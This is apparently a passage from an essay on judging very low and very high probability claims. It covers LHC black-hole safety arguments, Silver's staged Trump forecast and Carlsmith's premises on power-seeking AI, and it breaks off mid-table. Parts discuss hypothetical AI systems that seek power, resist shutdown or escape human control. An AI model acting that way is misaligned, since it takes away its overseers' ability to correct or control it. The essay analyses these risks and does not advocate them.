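The power-seeking theorem also describes a model unlike the world. Real systems rarely follow the best possible plan, they see only part of their surroundings, and people choose their training with some care. A formal proof in Lean would make the theorem more certain without making the model more realistic. Tests of how often trained systems resist being switched off would be much better evidence about real systems.

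A reader who accepts both critiques should put less weight on these theorems and judge the informal case for power-seeking on its merits. Thornley's critique also suggests that readers may not check the mathematics cited in a verbal argument. By Thornley's account, the mistake about coherence theorems survived for more than a decade, though anyone could have found it by looking up what the theorems state. The first commenter disputes this, saying that critics had already raised the same objection in other words.

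## The particle collider safety argument: claims of very small risk

The power-seeking theorems describe simple models that may not resemble real AI systems. Particle physicists, by contrast, used some of the best-tested theories in science to argue that a new collider could not destroy the Earth. Their argument is much more rigorous than any in the debate about AI, so it is a good test of how low a probability of disaster an argument can justify.

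CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva to smash protons together at record energies. Critics had three main fears. A collision might create a bubble of a different kind of vacuum, which would expand and destroy everything it reached. It might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might make a tiny black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth.

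### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth since it formed. One with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts strikes a stationary proton as hard as two LHC protons strike each other. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the planet's surface and 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10²² collisions. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's entire programme on Earth about 100,000 times.

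The cosmic-ray argument is enough for vacuum bubbles, because a bubble would expand wherever it formed and however fast it was moving. But speed matters for strangelets and black holes. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a new object might emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it makes flies on at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up, and a black hole might pass straight through the Earth.

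Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, had pointed out this loophole when critics raised the strangelet fear about RHIC, an earlier American collider. They replaced the simple argument with one about cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, since a few of these meet almost head-on. Any slow strangelets they made would collect in the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. From this they derived an upper bound of about two in a billion per year on RHIC's risk.

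They concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, showed that this does not follow. The bound was two in a billion per year, which adds up to one over 500 million years, so it allows a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth during such a run. The true risk could be far lower, but the bound alone could not justify calling the run safe. A second safety study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied partly on the Moon's survival. According to Kent, its first version said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors withdrew such remarks after Kent's criticism.

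### Black holes that do not evaporate

General relativity implies that the LHC cannot make black holes, because gravity between particles is far too weak. In some speculative theories, however, space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) argues that the LHC would be safe even if one of these theories were true. Its argument has three layers, each meant to hold if the previous one fails.

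The safety argument begins with the standard expectation that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost instantly by Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed this radiation, so the argument also covers the case in which it does not exist. Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge, and electrical forces would stop a charged black hole inside the Earth or the Sun even if it arrived at nearly the speed of light. In that case, cosmic rays would have left many black holes in both long ago, yet the Earth and the Sun still exist.

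This second layer would not cover a black hole that lost its charge. But the Schwinger mechanism, which would remove the charge, depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, so it would be strange if it worked and Hawking radiation did not. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) points out that only Hawking radiation involves an effect across the black hole's horizon. It is therefore conceivable that a black hole could lose its charge without emitting Hawking radiation.

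The third layer therefore concerns black holes that are both stable and neutral. How fast they grow depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's lifetime to harm the Earth. Above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that quickly destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars. But astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges together cover every possible distance, so no dangerous case is left. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in stars, and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

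A panel of physicists endorsed this conclusion in the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, but added that the white dwarf argument would need more work before it could cover much more powerful colliders. Sokolov and Pshirkov did some of that work for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy. They could rule out charged black holes, but for neutral ones the evidence "leaves some loophole". They also found that a simplification in one of Giddings and Mangano's calculations undercounts the black holes the Earth would trap, and would miss roughly a third to a half of them at the higher energy. The case for the LHC's safety did not depend on that count, because the white dwarf argument rules out the dangerous cases however many black holes the Earth traps.

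The Earth's survival since the LHC started is very weak evidence about black holes, because even dangerous ones would take hundreds of thousands of years to grow. The LHC's searches for microscopic black holes are more informative, and *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) reports that they have found none.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Physicists have not published a probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Ord and colleagues argue against taking such a figure at face value, because it is the risk only if the argument behind it is sound.

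Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. By the law of total probability, the risk is

(0.999 × 0.000000001) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the risk stated in the report, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. If the stated risk had been 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million. Once the stated risk is well below the contribution from a possible flaw, lowering it further barely changes the total.

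Ord and colleagues based the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw on retraction rates. Cokol, Iossifov and others found that journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit, since journals retract a paper only when somebody notices a serious flaw. By Lamport's count, a third of algebra papers contained errors, but most of those errors did not invalidate the results. Neither figure measures how often a safety report contains a flaw that would change its conclusion, so one in a thousand is a guess, and one that is fairly favourable to a long argument.

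### Theory, model and calculation

A risk estimate can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might take Newton's laws as the theory. The model describes the particular case, including where the asteroid is, how fast it is moving and which other bodies matter. The calculation then works out the probability. Ord and colleagues treat mistakes in calculation as independent of the other two, which gives

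P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's laws are not exactly right, but they are good enough for most asteroids.

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a gap in its theory. Physicists did not yet know that radioactivity heats the planet. A calculation error destroyed a NASA spacecraft at Mars in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric ones. Even simple calculations often go wrong. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, although a mistake can kill. Ord and colleagues infer that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk assessors. The strangelet paper by Dar and colleagues needs about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000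 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, which is far larger than the risk the paper was supposed to bound.

People often check the calculation in an argument without checking the rest. Gwern quotes an example from the mathematician Richard Hamming. Before the first atomic bomb test, a physicist asked Hamming to check the arithmetic behind the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct, but Hamming doubted the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen because nobody could have done experiments at the necessary energies. The physicist replied that he wanted Hamming to check only the arithmetic.

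### Castle Bravo

The best-known example in Ord and colleagues' paper is an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. On 1 March 1954, scientists from Los Alamos exploded a new device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands, where about 665 people received excessive doses of radiation. It also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

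According to the usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, the designers' model left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew lithium-6 would produce tritium, which burns in a fusion explosion, but supposedly assumed the more common lithium-7 would do nothing. Fast neutrons can also split lithium-7 and release tritium, and on this account the extra tritium roughly doubled the yield.

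The story is plausible because physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. One of the first published measurements of the reaction, which covered only part of it, appeared on the day of the test. By July, the Los Alamos estimate of how readily the reaction occurs had risen more than sixfold.

But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say the explanation is false. Modern computer simulations of the bomb at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. At their request, the Livermore laboratory checked this with its own software and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect the designers may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but think the real cause may never be known.

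Ord and colleagues' broader point still holds after this correction. Skilled physicists who knew the stakes made a prediction that was wrong by a factor of about two or more, and if Bates and Chadwick's guess is right, the fault was still in the model. The case also shows how long a wrong explanation can last even among experts, since the lithium story appears in Los Alamos's own internal documents. We can't use Bravo to estimate how often such predictions fail, because people remember it for going wrong.

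### What if the safety argument is flawed?

The weakest number in the one-in-a-million calculation is the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit this is the hardest part to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the stated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
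|---|---|
| One in ten | About one in 10,000 |
| One in a thousand | About one in a million |
| One in a million | About two in a billion |
| One in a billion | About one in a billion |

For the LHC, a low estimate of the risk given a flaw in the safety argument seems reasonable. A mistake in the white dwarf calculation would not affect whether black holes evaporate through Hawking radiation. A disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that do not evaporate, and a Schwinger mechanism that works even though Hawking radiation does not. If a physicist gave each of these one chance in twenty and treated them as independent, the chance of all three would be one in 8,000. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below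 0.15%, or about one in 670. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The three conditions provide one, though a flaw in basic physics could undermine several parts of it at once.

The flaws found in collider safety arguments also left the conclusions intact. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This record is encouraging, but it has the same bias they identified, since nobody would be left to report a flaw that had led to the end of the world. The white dwarf argument largely avoids this bias, because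 people on Earth could survive to see black holes destroying distant stars.

Several independent arguments can shrink the risk much further. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe would then be one in a thousand, this adds only one in a billion to the total. Ord and colleagues accept this and praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers. But the layers are not fully independent, because the same two people wrote all three, and Mangano also co-wrote the CERN review that relied on them. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends that someone play devil's advocate and look for ways things could go wrong. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that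 it is real.

A more general objection is that this method could make anything look dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. This answer is less help with a new experiment, because an inventive critic can usually think of some mechanism for disaster. Kent argues that, even on lenient assumptions, a risk of global catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year to be consistent with policy on radiation. If every safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, meeting that limit requires the risk to be one in a trillion or less even if the argument fails. Hardly anyone could demonstrate this for a novel experiment, so strictly applying both Kent's limit and the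 allowance for flawed arguments would forbid a great deal of harmless research.

The method is more useful as a warning against false precision than as a way to calculate risks. An invented number can overstate a risk as well as understate it. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said that calculations had put the risk of igniting the atmosphere at slightly under three in a million. Kent could find no calculation that would give that figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high.

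### The same limit on arguments for doom

Ord and colleagues note that their reasoning also works in reverse. When an argument puts a probability very close to zero, allowing for mistakes almost always raises it. When an argument puts a probability very close to one, allowing for mistakes lowers it. In general, if X is the catastrophe,

P(unsound) × P(X | unsound) ≤ P(X) ≤ 1 − P(unsound) × P(not X | unsound)

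Suppose one long argument concludes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, and another concludes that it is 99.9%. A reader who considers one of these arguments and thinks it is 80% likely to be sound should end up with the following probabilities of catastrophe.

| Reader's probability if the argument is unsound | After the argument for safety | After the argument for doom |
|---|---|---|
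| 10% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 89.9% |
| 90% | 18.1% | 97.9% |

An 80% chance of being sound is generous for an argument with twenty or more steps.

The LHC's defenders could point out that stars had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. Neither side of the debate about AI risk has comparable evidence, because nobody has observed thousands of civilisations building advanced AI. Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument matters less to people who put the risk at 10% or 20%, because the flaw could move their estimate either way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related argument that the probabilities people claim for AI risk are far from tiny, so the worry that a big enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything is irrelevant.

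The limit applies to what a single argument can support, so further independent evidence could still justify a more extreme figure. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, or at one in a million, has to show either that their argument is very unlikely to be flawed or that the outcome they predict would be very likely even if it were.

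## Nate Silver's six stages: when multiplying probabilities misleads

A forecaster can arrive at a very low probability by multiplying several moderate ones, even without a theory as strong as the physicists'. In August 2015, the American election forecaster Nate Silver used this method to give Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump was leading the polls at the time, and he won the nomination the following year. Writers on AI risk still argue about what went wrong, because several of them use the same method. Joe Carlsmith, for example, multiplies the probabilities of six premises.

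### Six coin tosses

Silver listed six hurdles that Trump had to clear. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online article about the forecast, gives his names for them: "Free-for-all" (surviving a crowded early contest), "Heightened scrutiny" (surviving closer attention from voters), "Iowa and New Hampshire" (doing well in the first states to vote), "Winnowing" (outlasting his rivals), "Delegate accumulation" (collecting enough delegates) and "Endgame" (defeating any attempt by party leaders to stop him at the end). Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each hurdle. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

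By March 2016 Trump had cleared the first four stages. With two left, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but Yudkowsky pointed out that bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%.

The number of hurdles was arbitrary, as Peter Bruce notes in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* With a 50% chance of clearing each one, four hurdles would have given Trump a 6% chance and seven would have given him less than 1%.

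Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found a contradiction by applying Silver's method to the other candidates. All seventeen candidates had to attract attention, withstand scrutiny and collect delegates. If each had one chance in 64, their chances would add up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win. This is slightly unfair to Silver, because hostile party leaders were a bigger obstacle for Trump than for most of his rivals. But the average candidate must have had a chance of about 6%, and Trump was ahead in the polls.

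Trump's nomination does not by itself show that 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Silver made this point in May 2016, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, though he also admitted that his early forecasts were overconfident. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's suggestion that he should have started at 10–12%. Someone who said 12% in August would also have expected Trump to lose. The nomination was six times as likely under a 12% forecast as under a 2% forecast, so it is only moderate evidence that 12% was better. The gap between 25% and 74% in March is more informative about the method because both figures estimate the same event at the same time, though markets can also be wrong.

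Silver mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model. He had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were, as Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. But the modern nomination process dates only from 1972, and Morris doubts that a model based on so few contests would have done much better.

### Three ways to get the stages wrong

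Yudkowsky's main complaint is that Silver probably did not use conditional probabilities, as the chain rule requires. The figure for the fifth stage should be Trump's chance of passing it given that he has passed the first four, and a candidate who has done that is much stronger than Trump looked in August. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August trying to collect delegates the following spring.

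A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump's support is solid, in which case he clears each hurdle 95% of the time. Otherwise he clears each one 45% of the time. Any single hurdle, considered on its own in August, is then an even bet:

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5

But his chance of clearing all six is

0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.08

This is about five times Silver's figure. Each stage Trump survives also makes it more likely that his support is solid, so his chances improve faster than they would with independent coin tosses.

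| Hurdles cleared so far | Chance of nomination with coin tosses | Chance if support may be solid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 1 | 3% | 16% |
| 2 | 6% | 30% |
| 3 | 13% | 48% |
| 4 | 25% | 68% |
| 5 | 50% | 86% |

The 10%, 95% and 45% are invented, but they show that a forecaster could have given Trump an even chance at each hurdle and a low chance overall in August, and still been close to the markets by March. *Multiple stage fallacy* likewise allows that a low starting probability may have been reasonable. On this view, Silver's mistake was to think that Trump would have at most an even chance at each of the last two hurdles, even after clearing the first four.

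Even people who know the rule find it hard to follow. Yudkowsky thinks we change our minds much less when we imagine a surprise than when we experience one. In early January 2016, before anyone had voted, Silver put Trump's chance at 12% or 13%. If Trump had cleared two stages by then, the coin-toss method would have given 6%, so Silver had already raised his estimate further than his own method implied.

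*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, argues that this problem is worst when forecasters disagree. If the early stages surprise a sceptic, the sceptic should start to trust whoever predicted them, even without understanding that person's reasons. The post gives the example of a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for that bet are unrelated to the first three. Someone who multiplies the probabilities in advance has to imagine this loss of confidence before any stage has happened.

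The second fault Yudkowsky identifies is overlooking other routes to the outcome. Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, so he never had to clear the "Endgame" hurdle. Removing that hurdle would have doubled Silver's figure to only about 3%. Yudkowsky originally thought this fault had little effect on Silver's forecast, though he had often seen it elsewhere.

The third fault is to give every stage a middling probability. Suppose a commuter's train arrives on time nine days out of ten, and someone divides the journey into twelve stages, such as the driver turning up, the doors closing and the first signal being green. If they give each stage a cautious-sounding 95%, they get only a 54% chance that the train will be on time. To get 90%, they would need to give each stage more than 99% on average, which may feel reckless to anyone who has read about overconfidence.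 The markets' figure implied roughly 90% for one of Trump's last two hurdles and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky notes that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used about thirty stages to estimate the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

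Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had used conditional probabilities and had explained this in a footnote. For example, he had estimated the chance that his cryonics organisation would go bankrupt given that society did not collapse. He had also looked for other ways cryonics could work, mainly reviving the body itself instead of scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He put that at under 0.1% because the preserving chemicals are toxic. He also wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

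Kaufman conceded more on the other points. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected this. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully take them into account. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky's post also appeared, showed how this could affect the cryonics estimate. If an organisation keeps people frozen until revival is possible, the most likely explanation may be that cryonics became popular and well funded. More people would then be working on revival, which would make most of the later obstacles smaller, and nobody can trace every such connection among thirty stages.

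Kaufman supports the method with an example from business. Companies often estimate what share of website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step. If 1,000 people visit, 200 look at a product, 50 of those put it in a basket and 30 pay, the rates are 20%, 25% and 60%, and their product is 3%. Kaufman says that such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate. But unlike forecasters of advanced AI, a company can count how many people reach each step. Only those people can go on to the next step, so the rates it measures are automatically the conditional ones that the calculation needs.

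The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, is a better comparison. A former participant, quoted by another commenter on the forum, recalled that the top forecasters used this method "all the time" and did not remember anyone thinking it inaccurate. This is a good reason not to reject the method outright, as Yudkowsky does. But it is one person's memory, and the top forecasters may have done well despite the method. They also learned how their questions turned out, so they could notice if the probabilities they got by multiplying were consistently too low. People who estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe get no such feedback.

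### Too many ways to go wrong

The opposite mistake is to list so many routes to an outcome that it seems almost certain. Suppose a surveyor tells a homeowner that the roof could leak this winter in ten different ways, through cracked tiles, blocked gutters, loose flashing and so on. The homeowner doesn't want to dismiss any of them and gives each a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

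1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

But if roofs like this leak in only one winter in twenty, the average chance for each route should be about 0.5%. The modest-sounding estimate of 10% was about twenty times too high.

The faults are the same as in Silver's forecast, but here they push the total up. People hesitate to give a route a probability as low as 0.5%, just as they hesitate to give a stage one as high as 99%. They may also treat the routes as independent when the same good workmanship would block most of them. Someone motivated to reach a pessimistic answer will also be tempted to add another route.

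This can happen in arguments about AI even when no one does a calculation. A writer might describe ten ways that AI could cause a catastrophe and remark that only one has to happen. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40%, but if each had a 0.5% chance, it would be about 5%. The number of ways doesn't show which figure is closer, so the reader needs other evidence. A writer who lists ten safeguards, any of which could save humanity, can exaggerate safety in the same way.

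A list of ways to fail is also a list of things that must all go right. Suppose humanity survives only if engineers solve 24 separate problems, and they have a 95% chance of solving each. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 29% chance of survival. Someone who argues for doom this way is applying Silver's method to survival and has to answer the same objections. A team that has solved the first twenty problems is probably good at this kind of problem, or has found that they are easier than they looked, so its chance of solving the next one may be well above 95%. But if most of the problems have a single cause that nobody understands, the team may fail at nearly all of them, and 29% could be far too high.

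### Bets on coloured marbles

Psychologists have tested how people judge events with several parts, and their results do not all agree. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out only if all seven draws from a bag that was 90% red came up red, with the marble put back each time. A third paid out if at least one of seven draws from a bag that was 10% red came up red.

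| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red seven times in a row, from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Red once, from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Red at least once in seven draws, from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to the simple bet, and preferred the simple bet to betting on at least one red in seven draws. Both times they chose the bet that was less likely to win. They seem to have started from the chance of red on a single draw, 90% or 10%, and not adjusted it enough for the number of draws. The bets' chances of winning are so close that these choices show the direction of the error but little about its size.

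Bar-Hillel's subjects judged a chain of requirements too likely, while Yudkowsky describes people judging one too unlikely, but the two errors arise differently. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the probability of each independent draw and went wrong by combining the probabilities intuitively. A forecaster like Silver multiplies correctly but has to guess the probabilities. A reader who finds each step of a long argument plausible and never multiplies will probably trust the conclusion too much, as Bar-Hillel's subjects trusted the seven draws. The same reader may trust it too little after writing down a cautious number for each step and multiplying. Bar-Hillel's results also suggest that people underestimate a danger with many independent routes if they judge it by how unlikely each route is.

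### Doctors who forgot appendicitis

Describing the routes in detail has the opposite effect. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. An event seems more likely when someone "unpacks" it into specific possibilities, and less likely when they unpack the alternative. For example, people would normally give "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing.

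Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" in the short list covered the same conditions as the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" in the long list combined. Yet doctors gave those conditions an average of 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

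This shows the two groups were inconsistent, but not which was closer to the truth. Some doctors with the short list may have forgotten about appendicitis, in which case the longer list led to better judgements.

A second experiment did show an error. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live for between one and ten years, or live for more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to about 100%. They were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. All four were also higher than the frequencies in published studies.

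When the researchers gave medical students in Toronto only two possibilities, that the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, their average estimates were 78% and 21%. These add up to 99%, so mentioning a possibility is not enough to make people overrate it. They overrate it when the alternative contains several possibilities that nobody has spelled out. The effect can also change decisions. Another group of students read about a patient with a fever and a headache, and 32% recommended a brain scan when the description named five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when it named only sinusitis.

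These experiments support the worry about listing too many routes. Listing in detail the ways AI could escape human control can raise a reader's estimate of the danger without any new evidence, and doing the same for the ways people could regain control can lower it. The experiments do not directly support Yudkowsky's complaint about stages, because the doctors divided an event into alternatives, any one of which was enough, while Silver divided one into requirements that all had to be met.

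Researchers could test whether dividing a question into stages helps by giving several hundred questions to two randomly chosen groups of forecasters. One group would estimate each outcome directly, the other would multiply the probabilities of stages, and the researchers would compare both sets of estimates with what happened. Neither Yudkowsky nor Kaufman cites a test like this. Yudkowsky's post relies on two examples, one of which has no known outcome because nobody has yet tried to revive a frozen person. Kaufman ended his reply by asking for more examples. *Multiple stages of fallacy* agrees with Yudkowsky that the method gives answers that are too low, but admits to having seen no good evidence of this from past forecasts. The known faults are therefore good reasons to check a calculation that uses stages, but not to assume that its answer is too low.

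### Is a long argument weak because it is long?

Some critics think length alone counts against the case for AI doom. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner divides the arguments into two kinds. The "bad" ones are long lists of claims, most without evidence and some obviously wrong. The "weak" ones are short and amount to little more than the point that powerful systems can be unpredictable. Zoellner puts the chance of doom at 2–20%, which he calls very low compared with most people on LessWrong. Elsewhere he has said that a strong argument should fit into a sentence or two, because a longer one has more details that all need to be true.

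Defenders of the long arguments reply that length depends largely on what the reader already accepts. A specialist may need two sentences where a newcomer needs twenty pages, because the newcomer must first learn what training is and why a system might pursue aims nobody intended. Many of those pages define terms, give examples or rule out misunderstandings. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, so a badly chosen example about chess doesn't make it any less likely.

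This is a good reply to the claim about length, but it doesn't make the short version of the argument any stronger. If the conclusion requires six claims, the argument is equally likely to be sound whether the author explains all six in sixty pages or mentions two and assumes the rest. Zoellner's critics offered their own short argument that AI will not have values friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give an AI system any particular values. One commenter objected that this assumes AI systems will have stable values and act on them, which many people outside the field would dispute. A long argument at least lets readers see such premises and reject them.

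Zoellner's better complaint is that some lists are not organised into an argument. His main example is *A List of Lethalities*, a well-known list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. If readers can't tell whether its items are separate routes to disaster or steps in a single argument, they don't know how much a good objection to one item matters.

A reader can find the claims that matter by supposing that each one in turn is false and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The conclusion of an argument about AI risk usually doesn't follow without the claim that misaligned systems will seek power. A claim about the year in which such systems will arrive often makes no difference, unless the conclusion has a deadline. The same test works on long arguments for safety, and it usually shows that far fewer claims matter than the text contains.

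### Checking a set of stages

Following Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam's objection, a reader can check an estimate by applying the same method to the opposite outcome. Suppose a sceptic names six things that must happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, gives each 70%, and gets about 12%. Someone else could name six things that must happen for humanity to stay in control, such as engineers detecting dangerous faults, companies fixing them and governments enforcing the rules. At 70% each, these also give about 12%. Humanity must either avoid a catastrophe or suffer one, so the two results should add up to 100%, but they add up to only about 24%. Some of the stages' probabilities must be too low, or one of the outcomes must have routes that nobody listed. The two lists should also be about equally detailed. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend this to doctors, because people tend to neglect possibilities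 that nobody has named.

Estimating two neighbouring stages together can reveal that the separate estimates were too close to 50%. Someone might give a 50% chance that companies will deploy misaligned systems and a 50% chance that those systems, if deployed, will seek power, which makes 25% for both. If the same person thinks there is a 40% chance that companies will deploy misaligned systems that seek power, at least one of the three figures has to change. This check is usually worth trying on the stages that seem most closely connected.

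Before estimating the probability of a late stage, it helps to write down the most likely story of how the earlier ones came true. If companies have deployed badly misaligned systems, they have probably missed or ignored several warnings, so the chance that they will also fail to stop those systems may be much higher than it seems today. But if they deployed the systems only because they had reliable ways to shut them down, a takeover becomes less likely.

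A forecaster can allow for other routes by adding the probability that the outcome happens without all the stages. Similarly, a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is unsound. The added probability is small when the stages are necessary and large when the author has described one scenario out of many.

Anyone who disagrees with the overall probability can work out how much the stage estimates would have to change. If each of the six stages has a probability of 68%, the overall probability is about 10%. If each has 89%, it is about 50%. Two people that far apart on the conclusion may therefore differ by only about twenty percentage points on each stage. They will probably learn more by looking for evidence on the one or two stages where they differ most than by arguing about the overall probability.

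## Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument for AI risk

Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk uses the same method as Silver's forecast, but more carefully. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the usual argument into six premises and multiplies their probabilities to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He made each probability conditional on the earlier premises and warned readers about the three faults of staged estimates.

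The argument is about AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, could plan but lacked this third property, because it had no information about anything beyond the board.

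| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
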